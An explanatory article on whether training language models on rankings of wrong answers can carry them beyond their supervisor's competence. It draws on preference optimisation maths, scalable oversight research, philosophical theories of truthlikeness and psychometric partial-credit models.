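# Ranking wrong answers by degree of error: can it train AI systems beyond their supervisor's competence?

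## The problem: supervising work that nobody can check against an answer

Ranking wrong answers by degree of error is a proposed way to train an AI system, the student, on tasks for which nobody has the right answer. A supervisor, which can be a person or a model, compares two wrong answers and marks the one that is less wrong. Training then shifts the student towards the marked answer and away from the other. The hope is that enough comparisons will move the student towards the truth, and perhaps as far as answers the supervisor could not have produced.

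Most training methods need somebody who knows more than the student, or at least some way of telling when the student is right. Imitation needs a person who can write a good answer. Where nobody can easily write one but a program can recognise one, developers let the model try and then check the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, gives mathematics and code as standard cases, since a program can compare a sum with its known result or run a patch through a set of tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes the reward for an exactly checkable task as

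$$R(y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*]$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer and $y^*$ is the reference answer, which is known to be correct. The reward is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. Computing the reward requires $y^*$ or a test that can substitute for it.

Developers rely on human judges for work that no program can check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) notes that this is very effective when the judges can tell good behaviour from bad. As a case where they cannot, it gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run.

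Some tasks have neither a reference answer nor a competent judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) mentions a unified theory of physics, which is beyond present human expertise, and doctoral-level summaries of scientific literature, which experts could write but only at great cost. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at the skills a task needs, and the problem remains open. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that familiar proposals, such as having capable models debate each other, might not scale to superhuman systems.

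### Answers of 8 and 11 when the truth is 5

*Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a puzzle. The task is to find the shortest route between two towns on a map where roads of various lengths join the towns. The shortest route has length 5. A model offers one route of length 8 and another of length 11.

If the shortest route has length 5, a checker that only tests for a match with it gives routes of length 8 and 11 the same score, zero. A supervisor who has never found the shortest route can still add up the roads and see that 8 is shorter than 11. No valid route can be shorter than the shortest one, so the shorter of two valid routes is always closer to it in length. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, describe the same method for tours through many cities, where it may be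 impossible for any computer to find the best tour. A program confirms that a tour visits every city exactly once, adds up its length and compares it with other tours of the same cities.

The ranking depends heavily on checking that the route exists. If the model could answer with a bare number, "3" would look better than 8, even though the map has no route of that length. The puzzle is also unusually easy to supervise because its routes have lengths to add. For most tasks, researchers need a wrongness proxy, a measurable stand-in for degree of error such as the share of factual claims that are false.

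A wrong-over-wrong pair is two incorrect answers to the same question, with the less wrong one marked. Such pairs could help most on questions that are too hard for the student. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that when a model fails a question on every attempt, it learns nothing from that question under right-or-wrong rewards, because every attempt earns the same zero. Ranking the failed attempts by how wrong they are gives the model better attempts to move towards.

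### How a model learns from an answer, and how it learns from a comparison

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, given the question and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of those steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

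If a route takes three tokens to write, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, it will write that route 36% of the time. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the total for the rest. Training adjusts the model's parameters to move probability between answers.

Supervised fine-tuning does this by imitation. Somebody supplies an answer, and training lowers $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which makes that answer more probable, token by token. If the best answer anyone has is the route of 8, the student learns to give it, and nothing in the data marks it as a mistake. This leads to the worry that the strength of the available supervision limits how capable the model can become, which Geng and colleagues describe before arguing against it.

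Preference optimisation starts with two answers to the same question, written by a generator that may be the student itself. A judge marks the better answer as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, since it can be merely "less incorrect" than the rejected one.

The older way of using such pairs has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a language model altered so that it reads a question and an answer and puts out a single number $r(x, y)$. Training fits these numbers to the judge's choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

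$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the judge is as likely to pick one answer as the other. If the route of 8 scores two points more than the route of 11, the model predicts that the judge will pick it 88% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. A reward model fitted to wrong-over-wrong pairs therefore has no score at which answers start to be correct.

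The second stage is reinforcement learning. The student writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective carries a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the student from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The reference model is unrelated to a reference answer. The penalty keeps the student close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The reward model also scores answers that no judge has compared. If it has learned from 8 and 11 that shorter is better, and the student writes the route of 5, that route will get the highest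 score of the three.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to get the same result without a separate reward model. They worked out which student would be optimal for a given reward, turned the equation round to express the reward in terms of the student's own probabilities, and put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises

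$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data. Each fraction divides the probability that the student now gives an answer by the probability that the reference model gives it, so its logarithm is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The loss falls as the chosen answer's logarithm rises relative to the rejected answer's. The factor $\beta$ multiplies the whole difference. (Yao and colleagues print it only on the chosen answer's term, which is probably a slip.) When $\beta$ is large, a small shift in the probabilities is enough to make the loss small, so the student stays near its starting point.

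Suppose the student initially gives the route of 8 a probability of 0.3 and the route of 11 a probability of 0.4. Before training, both fractions equal one, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. If training changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.2, the logarithms become 0.288 and −0.693, a difference of 0.981. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops to about 0.645.

If two wrong routes open with the same road, the probability of that opening appears in both logarithms and cancels in the subtraction. The loss therefore does not directly lower the probability of a mistake in that shared opening.

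### What "past the supervisor" can mean

A claim that a student has gone beyond its supervisor can refer to three different bars.

Beating the data means doing better than the best answer in the training set, as when a student that has seen only routes of 8 and 11 finds a route of 7. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version for imitation, in which the model must earn a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its data. The test case is chess, with a model that sees only games by players below a certain rating. A model can beat its data without learning from rankings. When many players each make different blunders, a model that always plays their most common move can avoid those blunders. A student may also be better than its data before training begins. Geng and colleagues guard against both possibilities by requiring that the chosen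 answers be no better than the student's current level, that supervised fine-tuning on those answers fail to help, and that preference optimisation on the pairs still improve the student beyond the quality of the chosen answers.

A student can beat its supervisor without beating the data, because the supervisor need not have written any of the answers. Someone who can add, but who never finds a route shorter than 12 without help, can still rank a route of 8 above one of 11. A student that learns to give the 8 then outdoes the supervisor but only matches the best answer in the data. If the supervisor could have found a route of 6, a student that finds one of 7 has beaten the data but not the supervisor. Burns and colleagues add that a strong student may already have the knowledge the task needs, in which case a weak supervisor only has to draw it out. The result is just as useful to anyone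 who wants the answer, but it is weaker evidence that rankings can lead a model to something it did not know.

Researchers can test methods against this bar with an arrangement called sandwiching, in which the model's ability falls between that of non-expert supervisors and that of experts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), the supervisors understand the task but lack the skill to do it, or to oversee a model doing it, without help. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the experts can evaluate the output reliably, so they can measure how far the non-experts got.

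Once an AI system outperforms every available human at a task, nobody can grade its work by knowing better. The grade has to come from something other than human judgment, such as a won game or a proof that a computer can verify. A widely used scale of AI ability, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, reserves its top level for systems that outperform 100% of humans. For single skills, this is no longer a remote prospect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes current models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough.

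This leaves a gap in the evidence. To test whether rankings work, experimenters need tasks with known answers, which they withhold from training and use only to score the trained model. Both Burns et al. and Yao et al. do this. But the idea is meant for tasks without known answers, and applying the results to those tasks requires an argument as well as measurement.

### What has to hold

The proposal depends on three links:

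1. The supervisor can put errors in order.
2. The order carries information about the truth.
3. Training on the order makes correct answers likelier.

Yao and colleagues pose two research questions, one about the ability to order errors and one about the effect of training. They pay less attention to the link between the two, because using a proxy for wrongness assumes that link.

Wrong answers are easy to rank on the map but hard to rank almost everywhere else. Lambert gives the usual reason for optimism, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But a wrong-over-wrong pair contains no good answer, so the supervisor has to judge which answer is worse, perhaps on a question the supervisor could not have answered either.

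Even a perfect ordering may not help the student find the right answer. Suppose the shortest route from A to B goes through C and D. A route of length 11 goes through C and E, and a route of length 8 goes through F. A supervisor who ranks by length correctly rates the route of length 8 as less wrong, but it shares no roads with the shortest route, while the route of length 11 shares the road from A to C. The student therefore learns to avoid C, even though the shortest route goes through it.

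The effect of training is uncertain because the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. In the worked example, the routes of 8 and 11 end up with a combined probability of 0.6. The loss would be 0.645 whether the remaining 0.4 all went to the route of 5 or all went to a route of 20.

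## What makes one wrong answer less wrong than another

If the task is to find the shortest route on a map, the shorter of two wrong but valid routes is less wrong. For most questions, a supervisor has to choose among several ways to measure error, and that choice can change which of two answers ranks as less wrong.

The most obvious way to rank wrong answers is by their distance from the right one, but even for numbers there is more than one way to measure distance. In *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, Mărginean (2026) considers guesses at a sum of money that is actually 8 dollars. Guesses of 4 and 16 are both off by a factor of two, but 16 is off by twice as many dollars. In another example, a house contains 90 legs and everybody in it is able-bodied. Mărginean counts a guess of 94 as closer to the truth than 91, because legs come in pairs. Mărginean argues that no single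 formula fits all such cases.

A supervisor can also measure the share of an answer's parts that are correct, which suits a form with blanks or a list of facts. For work that proceeds in steps, such as a proof, the supervisor can find the first mistake and judge how severe it is, since the later steps build on it. The supervisor can also consider how much work the answer would take to repair, so that a program that fails every test because of one missing bracket counts as nearly right. Answers can also be ranked by the harm they would cause if somebody acted on them. By this measure, a dose 10 milligrams too high may be worse than one 10 milligrams too low, because it may poison the patient rather than only fail to help.

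### A good method with a bad result

Suppose a dish holds 100 cells and their number doubles every hour. After ten hours it will hold 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 cells. One model miscopies the starting number as 1,000, doubles it correctly ten times and answers 1,024,000. Another cubes the number of hours, on the grounds that cells spread in three dimensions, and answers 100 × 10³ = 100,000.

The cubing answer is much less wrong by distance, since it misses by 2,400 cells and the doubling answer misses by 921,600. The doubling answer is less wrong by severity of the first mistake, because a copying slip is less serious than a misunderstanding of growth. It is also easier to repair, since deleting one zero at the start corrects it, while the cubing answer needs a new method. Which answer does less harm depends on the use. Someone who only wants to know how large a dish to buy would do better with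 the cubing answer.

Somebody who wants to reuse the method would not. After twenty hours the dish would hold 104,857,600 cells. Doubling with the same slip gives a number ten times too high, and cubing gives 800,000, which is 131 times too low. (In plain distance the cubing answer is still closer, because a positive estimate that is too low can never miss by more than the true number.)

A student in training will reuse its method on other questions. Preference optimisation also raises the probability of the whole chosen answer, including the reasoning, so if the supervisor ranks these two answers by their final numbers, the student learns to cube. This is a good reason to rank by method where the supervisor can recognise a sound one. If the supervisor changes scale from pair to pair, the rankings may also be circular.

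### Four proxies, and what each one requires

Yao and colleagues needed scales that a program could apply to thousands of answers. They chose a different wrongness proxy for each of their four main tasks. Each proxy runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less wrong answers.

| Task | Proxy | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fill three blanks in a puzzle about related facts | Share of blanks filled correctly | The true entries |
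| Find the shortest route | Closeness of the route's length to the shortest length | The shortest and longest lengths |
| Write a biography | Share of facts that Wikipedia passages support | Trusted passages about the person |
| Choose an answer to a commonsense question | Plausibility score from Vera, a language model built for the purpose | A model whose training used true answers |

For routes, the formula is

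$$p(a) = 1 - \frac{|w_a - w^*|}{w_{\text{worst}} - w^*}$$

Here $w_a$ is the length of the answer's route, $w^*$ is the shortest length, and $w_{\text{worst}}$ is the length of the longest route that passes through no town twice. If the longest such route has length 17 and the shortest has length 5, a route of 8 scores 0.75 and a route of 11 scores 0.5. Computing the scores requires $w^*$, but ranking valid routes does not, since the shorter of two always scores higher.

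For the blanks, however, a program cannot count how many entries are right without knowing the true ones. Yao and colleagues point out that proxies often depend on true answers, or on models trained with them, and so are no help when nobody has the answers. They therefore use the proxies mainly to evaluate rankings that language models produce.

They also concede that a proxy may measure only the final answer and not the reasoning, as ranking by distance does with the cells. Vera's plausibility score estimates how true a statement seems, which Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Supplement to Truthlikeness*, distinguish from how similar it is to the truth. A wild guess that happens to be nearly right can therefore score below a familiar misconception. The share of supported facts doesn't measure how much a biography tells the reader. A biography with only two facts, both supported, scores 1, while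 one with 40 facts, 36 of them supported, scores 0.9.

### Popper's definition and its collapse

Philosophers have tried since about 1960 to find a general definition of closeness to the truth, which they call truthlikeness or verisimilitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) traces the effort to Karl Popper, a philosopher of science who held that scientific theories are probably all false and that science makes progress anyway. Both claims can be true only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. Simple cases seem easy to judge. The solar system has eight planets, so "nine" is closer to the truth than "nine billion".

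Popper's definition compares theories by their logical consequences. In the wording of Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), theory A is at least as close to the truth as theory B if all true consequences of B are consequences of A, and all false consequences of A are consequences of B. A is strictly closer if it also has a true consequence that B lacks, or lacks a false consequence that B has.

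In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under Popper's definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the proof, which also works on the map. The shortest route there has length 5. Let A be the claim that it has length 8, and B the claim that it has length 11.

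Suppose A has a true consequence $a$ that B lacks, such as "the length is under 10". Since A is false, it also has some false consequence $f$, such as "the length is over 7". Then A implies "$a$ and $f$", which is false because $f$ is false. B cannot imply "$a$ and $f$" because it does not imply $a$. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, and it fails Popper's test.

Suppose instead that B has a false consequence $g$ that A lacks, such as "the length is over 10". Consider "if $f$, then $g$", which here is "if the length is over 7, it is over 10". This is true, because in logic a conditional with a false first half counts as true. B implies it, because B implies $g$. A cannot imply it, because A implies $f$, and the two together would imply $g$. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, and A fails again.

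Adding a truth to a false theory therefore also adds a falsehood, and removing a falsehood from it also removes a truth. If the right answer is 5, Popper's definition does not count 8 as closer to the truth than 11.

If we counted only a theory's true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, any logically stronger version of a false theory would be closer to the truth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". According to Mapping Ignorance, Popper eventually replied that a precise definition was not necessary. Fine (2019), in *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, defends the original definition as a Pareto criterion, which a theory passes only if it is better than another in some respect and worse in none. Such a test can be reasonable,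 but it cannot rank wrong answers if none of them ever passes it.

### Counting mistakes, and Miller's objection

Much of the trouble comes from counting contrived consequences such as "if the length is over 7, it is over 10". One group of philosophers responded by counting only relevant consequences. Tichý instead proposed comparing the situation a theory describes with the actual one. His example was a report on weather with three basic traits: hot or cold, rainy or dry, windy or still. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the report "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake and "cold, dry and still" contains three. Yao and colleagues' count of correctly filled blanks follows the same principle.

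Reports that leave something open need a further rule. "Cold and dry" is compatible with wind, which makes two mistakes, and with still air, which makes three. Averaging over the possibilities gives 2.5, so "cold and dry" counts as less wrong than the more definite "cold, dry and still", which scores 3. Ilkka Niiniluoto, another philosopher in this debate, proposed a measure that favours definite claims. It averages the smallest number of mistakes in any possibility with the total across all of them. "Cold and dry" then gets (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and "cold, dry and still" gets (3 + 3)/2 = 3, so the order reverses. A supervisor has to choose between such measures when one wrong answer leaves a point open and another gets that point wrong.

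Niiniluoto would settle such disputes by adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other, giving neither priority. But any such adjustment has limits. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proved that a strong version of the similarity account cannot meet the demands of either rival approach without returning to Popper's trivial result.

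Miller's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns what counts as a single mistake. He called weather "minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether the weather is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new vocabulary can describe all the same weather. The true report becomes "hot, minnesotan and arizonan". The false ones are translated as follows.

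| Report | Mistakes | Same report in Miller's words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The best report has become the worst. Miller defined his words using ordinary ones, but the definitions can be reversed: weather is rainy exactly when it is hot and minnesotan, or cold and not minnesotan. Logic alone therefore gives no reason to call his words artificial and start from "rainy" instead.

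One serious reply is that some properties are more basic in nature, and that science can discover which. Tichý replied instead that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. Graham Oddie helped develop the geometry behind this reply, in which a possibility's identity depends partly on its neighbours. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbours because they differ in one trait, but their supposed translations differ in three, so at least one of the translations must fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this reply less than satisfying by itself. Two groups of forecasters, one using each vocabulary, could have the same evidence and make matching forecasts, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. Avoiding that result still requires saying that one vocabulary is better.

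In *Corroboration and uncertainty*, Eyre (2024) tries to do without such a judgment. Eyre turns the traits into numerical measurements with margins of error and carries those margins through the translation between vocabularies. "Cold, rainy, windy" then gets a penalty of 4 and "cold, dry, still" a penalty of 12 in both vocabularies. But these penalties assume that errors in heat, rain and wind are equal in size and independent of one another. Eyre notes that other margins would reverse the ranking, so it now depends on which margins are chosen instead of which vocabulary.

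The problem also arises when ranking ordinary answers, without contrived terms like "minnesotan". Unlike a puzzle with three blanks, a biography doesn't come already divided into parts. "She was born in Vienna in 1902" can count as one fact or two, so if both the place and the year are wrong, the biography's score depends on whether they count as one error or two. A supervisor can fix the division in advance according to what the answer is for, but the resulting ranking is only as good as that decision.

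### Estimating closeness without knowing the truth

All these measures compare an answer with the truth, which the supervisor does not know. Popper accepted this. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson 2016) quotes him as saying that there can be no criterion for applying the notion of truthlikeness, just as there is none for truth.

Niiniluoto suggested in 1977 that people can still estimate closeness. The supervisor lists the possible truths $C_1, C_2, \dots$, works out how close answer $A$ would be to each, and weights the results by how probable each possibility is on the evidence $e$:

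$$\mathbf{E}TL(A \mid e) = \sum_i TL(A \mid C_i)\, P(C_i \mid e)$$

$TL$ stands for truthlikeness and $\mathbf{E}$ for expected value, so the result is the answer's expected, or estimated, truthlikeness. (Niiniluoto calls this "verisimilitude", a word most philosophers use for truthlikeness itself.) Expected truthlikeness differs from the probability that the answer is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* gives the example of "seven planets", which has no chance of being true but is as close as a wrong answer can get. The entry also describes a simple model in which the estimate approaches the actual closeness as evidence accumulates. When a question is too hard for the supervisor, however, there is little evidence, and the estimate rests mostly on what the supervisor already believes.

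Squared distance shows what this does to a ranking. Let $t$ be the true number, and let the supervisor's beliefs about $t$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared distance of an answer $a$ is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[(a-t)^2] &= \mathbb{E}\big[\big((a-\mu)-(t-\mu)\big)^2\big] \\
&= (a-\mu)^2 - 2(a-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[t-\mu] + \mathbb{E}[(t-\mu)^2] \\
&= (a-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2
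\end{aligned}$$

The middle term disappears because $\mu$ is the mean of $t$, so $t - \mu$ averages to zero. The variance $\sigma^2$ is the same for every answer, so the order depends only on the distance between the answer and $\mu$. A supervisor who ranks by expected closeness to the truth therefore ranks by closeness to the supervisor's own mean guess, and no answer can rank above that guess.

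Suppose the true number is 50, and the supervisor thinks that 30 and 40 are equally likely. Then $\mu$ is 35 and $\sigma^2$ is 25. An answer of 36 has an expected squared distance of 26, an answer of 48 has 194, and the correct answer has 250. The supervisor therefore ranks 36 above 48, and 48 above the correct answer. It ranks 35 highest, even though it is certain that 35 is wrong.

Many of this supervisor's rankings are still correct, such as preferring 20 to 10. The supervisor ranks two numbers in the wrong order only if their midpoint lies between the supervisor's mean guess, 35, and the truth, 50. The midpoint of 10 and 20 is 15, which is outside that range, while the midpoint of 36 and 48 is 42, which is inside it. A student that starts at 10 can improve until it reaches 35, where the rankings would hold it. A student that starts at 80 would improve until it reached 50 and then get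 worse, because the supervisor would still prefer lower numbers.

Changing the measure of distance can change which answer ranks first, but that answer still depends on the supervisor's beliefs. *Loss functions* (2017) explains that the best estimate is the median of those beliefs if wrongness grows in proportion to distance, and the most probable value if every miss counts the same. A student that learns such a ranking perfectly ends up at the supervisor's best guess on that question and cannot use the ranking to improve on it.

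### Checks that do not pass through a guess

Ranking wrong answers can train a student beyond its supervisor's competence only if the ranking comes from something other than the supervisor's opinion of the correct answer. Ranking routes on a map by their total length works because the order is the same whatever the shortest possible length is, so the supervisor's guess at that length does not matter.

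Someone with partial knowledge can also rank answers that have several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who learns only that it is raining. They can rank "cold, rainy and windy" above "cold, dry and windy" without knowing anything about heat or wind, because the two reports agree on both. Likewise, a supervisor who can verify one date in a biography can rank two versions that differ only in that date. Miller's objection still applies, because the order is guaranteed only if rain is one of the traits that count.

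Other checks test an answer against the question. Someone who cannot work out the cube root of 2,000 can still cube a proposed answer. The cube of 12 is 1,728, which is 272 too low, and the cube of 13 is 2,197, which is 197 too high. So 13 looks better, and it is closer to the true root of about 12.6. But the check measures the error in the cube, not the root, so it can misrank answers that are about equally wrong. The cube of 13.15 is about 274 too high, so 13.15 looks slightly worse than 12 even though it is closer to the root. Such mistakes do not pull the student towards the supervisor's guess, though, and an exact answer always passes the check.

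Where no such check exists, the remaining hope is to pool the rankings of several supervisors who err independently, so that their overestimates and underestimates partly cancel.

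## Partial credit theory: when the kind of error reveals ability

Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests, rank wrong answers by what they indicate about an examinee's ability. A wrong answer can be informative if able people tend to make different mistakes from less able people. One wrong answer then counts as less wrong than another if abler examinees favour it when they fail, so nobody has to measure how far either answer is from the truth.

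If wrong answers do have such an order, a student that learns to prefer the less wrong ones is at least learning to prefer the mistakes that more capable answerers make. Whether this improves the student's own ability is a separate question about training.

### From right or wrong to partial credit

Item response theory is the branch of statistics that connects answers to ability. It represents a person's ability by a number θ, which nobody can observe directly, and gives the probability of each response at each value of θ. In its simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, every response is either right or wrong. A person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

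$$P(\text{right} \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}$$

If ability equals difficulty, the person has a 50% chance of being right. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and three units raise it to 95%. The formula simplifies to θ − δ when the chance is expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong.

Rasch's original model treats all mistakes alike. *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring* (Masters, 1982) uses the example $\sqrt{9.0/0.3-5}$, which equals 5. An examinee who divides and subtracts correctly but forgets the square root answers 25, and under Rasch's original model gets the same zero as someone who could not begin.

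Masters's partial credit model gives such a question several grades. Here grade 0 means that the examinee solved no part of it, grade 1 that they got as far as 30, grade 2 that they got as far as 25, and grade 3 that they reached 5. The model applies Rasch's formula to each pair of neighbouring grades:

$$\log\frac{P_r}{P_{r-1}} = \theta - \delta_r$$

$P_r$ is the probability of grade $r$, and $\delta_r$ is the step parameter between grades $r-1$ and $r$. To compare grades further apart, we add the steps between them. For grades 2 and 0 this gives $(\theta-\delta_1)+(\theta-\delta_2)$, or $2\theta-\delta_1-\delta_2$. Since the probabilities of all the grades must add up to one, the full model for a question with top grade $m$ is

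$$P_r = \frac{\exp\left(r\theta - \sum_{l=1}^{r}\delta_l\right)}{\sum_{s=0}^{m}\exp\left(s\theta - \sum_{l=1}^{s}\delta_l\right)}$$

For grade 0 the inner sum is empty and counts as zero.

Suppose the three step parameters are −1, 0 and 2. At θ = 0, the numerators for grades 0 to 3 are 1, 2.718, 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 15%, 40%, 40% and 5%. Grades 1 and 2 are equally likely because θ equals $\delta_2$, and a step parameter is the ability at which its two grades are equally likely.

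Verhelst and Verstralen argue in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* that we are not justified in reading $\delta_3$ as the difficulty of taking the square root for somebody who has already reached 25, although Masters described it that way. Each step parameter compares only the people who end in one of two neighbouring grades, as Tutz (2019) explains in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models*. In the example, 73% of the people who end in grade 0 or 1 are in grade 1, as Rasch's formula predicts for a difficulty of −1. But 85% of all examinees get past grade 0, because many of them go on to higher grades. If $\delta_1$ were the difficulty of the division, only 73% would get past it. A different model, the sequential model, describes a task that people solve one stage at a time.

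### What the category slope measures

In Masters's model, the log-odds between neighbouring grades rise by one for each unit of ability. Muraki's *A Generalized Partial Credit Model* lets this rate differ from question to question by replacing θ − δ with a(θ − δ). A question with a large $a$ separates strong from weak examinees sharply. The grades are still evenly spaced, since each grade adds the same $a$.

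R. Darrell Bock's nominal response model, published in 1972, drops the even spacing and the assumption that the answers have any order. It gives every kind of answer $k$ two numbers of its own:

$$P(k \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(a_k\theta + c_k)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j\theta + c_j)}$$

The constant $c_k$ reflects how common the answer is at θ = 0. The category slope $a_k$ reflects how the answer's share changes as ability rises. Masters's model is the special case with slopes 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Muraki's has slopes 0, $a$, $2a$, $3a$ and so on. Adding the same number to every slope leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between slopes matter.

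For two wrong answers $j$ and $k$, the shared denominator cancels:

$$\log\frac{P(j \mid \theta)}{P(k \mid \theta)} = (a_j - a_k)\,\theta + (c_j - c_k)$$

If $a_j$ exceeds $a_k$ by one, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of answer $j$ against answer $k$ by about 2.7. Someone who gives answer $j$ is therefore probably more able than someone who gives answer $k$, even though both answers are wrong.

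If the slopes are equal, the odds are the same for a beginner and an expert. We then learn nothing about an examinee's ability from which of the two mistakes they made, even if one answer is much closer to the truth. Suppose a question asks for a year, and everybody who doesn't know it picks a year at random. Someone whose guess is 5 years out knows no more than someone whose guess is 50 years out.

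The slopes can also be in the opposite order to the intended ranking. On the square-root question, somebody might guess 4 without calculating anything. A supervisor who ranks by distance from 5 prefers 4 to 25, but the examinee who answered 25 did two of the three operations correctly. If guessing has a slope of 0 and forgetting the square root has a slope of 2, the odds of 25 against 4 rise about sevenfold with each unit of ability, so the answer ranked as less wrong indicates lower ability.

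According to *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (Tutz, 2019), Bock's model describes ordered answers only if its slopes are in order. An analyst can check this by fitting the model to data. Masters's model does not allow this check because it fixes the slopes in advance, and Muraki's does not because it allows only one positive slope for the whole question. A mistaken ranking of the errors will show up in Masters's or Muraki's model only as a poor fit.

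When nobody knows the right answer, Bock's formula cannot determine which end of its scale represents high ability. If we reverse the sign of every slope and of every person's ability, all the probabilities stay the same. The model can therefore show that two mistakes come from opposite ends of the scale, but something else has to settle the direction, such as a few questions with known answers. *Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) settles it for a related family of models with a condition on the model. Greater ability must always raise the chance of answering every question correctly and lower the chance of getting every question wrong. Lee and Jo find that without this condition, flexible models are prone to recover the ability scale in the wrong direction.

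### When the errors themselves are in order

Fumiko Samejima's graded response model, published in 1969, treats a grade as a coarse record of a continuous performance. On each question the performance equals the examinee's ability plus random noise, and the grade depends on how many cut-off points it passes. The chance of reaching grade $r$ or higher is

$$P(\text{grade} \ge r \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{a(\theta-\lambda_r)}}{1+e^{a(\theta-\lambda_r)}}$$

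where $\lambda_r$ is the cut-off for grade $r$. The chance of getting exactly grade $r$ is the chance of reaching $r$ minus the chance of reaching $r+1$. The cut-offs must therefore rise from grade to grade, or some of these chances would be negative.

A ranking of errors needs more than a chance of reaching each grade that rises with ability. Suppose that weak examinees give the worst answer 50% of the time, a less wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time, while for strong examinees the figures are 20%, 10% and 70%. Strong examinees are more likely to do better than the worst answer (80% against 50%) and to be right (70% against 10%). But when they are wrong, they give the less wrong answer only half as often as the worst one, while weak examinees give it four-fifths as often, so among examinees who answer wrongly, the less wrong answer suggests lower ability.

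Hemker, Sijtsma and colleagues (1997), in *Stochastic ordering using the latent trait and the sum score*, construct a similar case where 40% of the people in the bottom grade exceed a certain ability but only 25% of those in the middle grade do. To rule this out, the odds of getting the higher grade rather than the lower one must rise with ability for every pair of grades. Tutz compares this condition with two looser definitions of an ordered model and proves that it implies both. A ranking of wrong answers needs this condition because the ranking compares two wrong answers without involving the right one.

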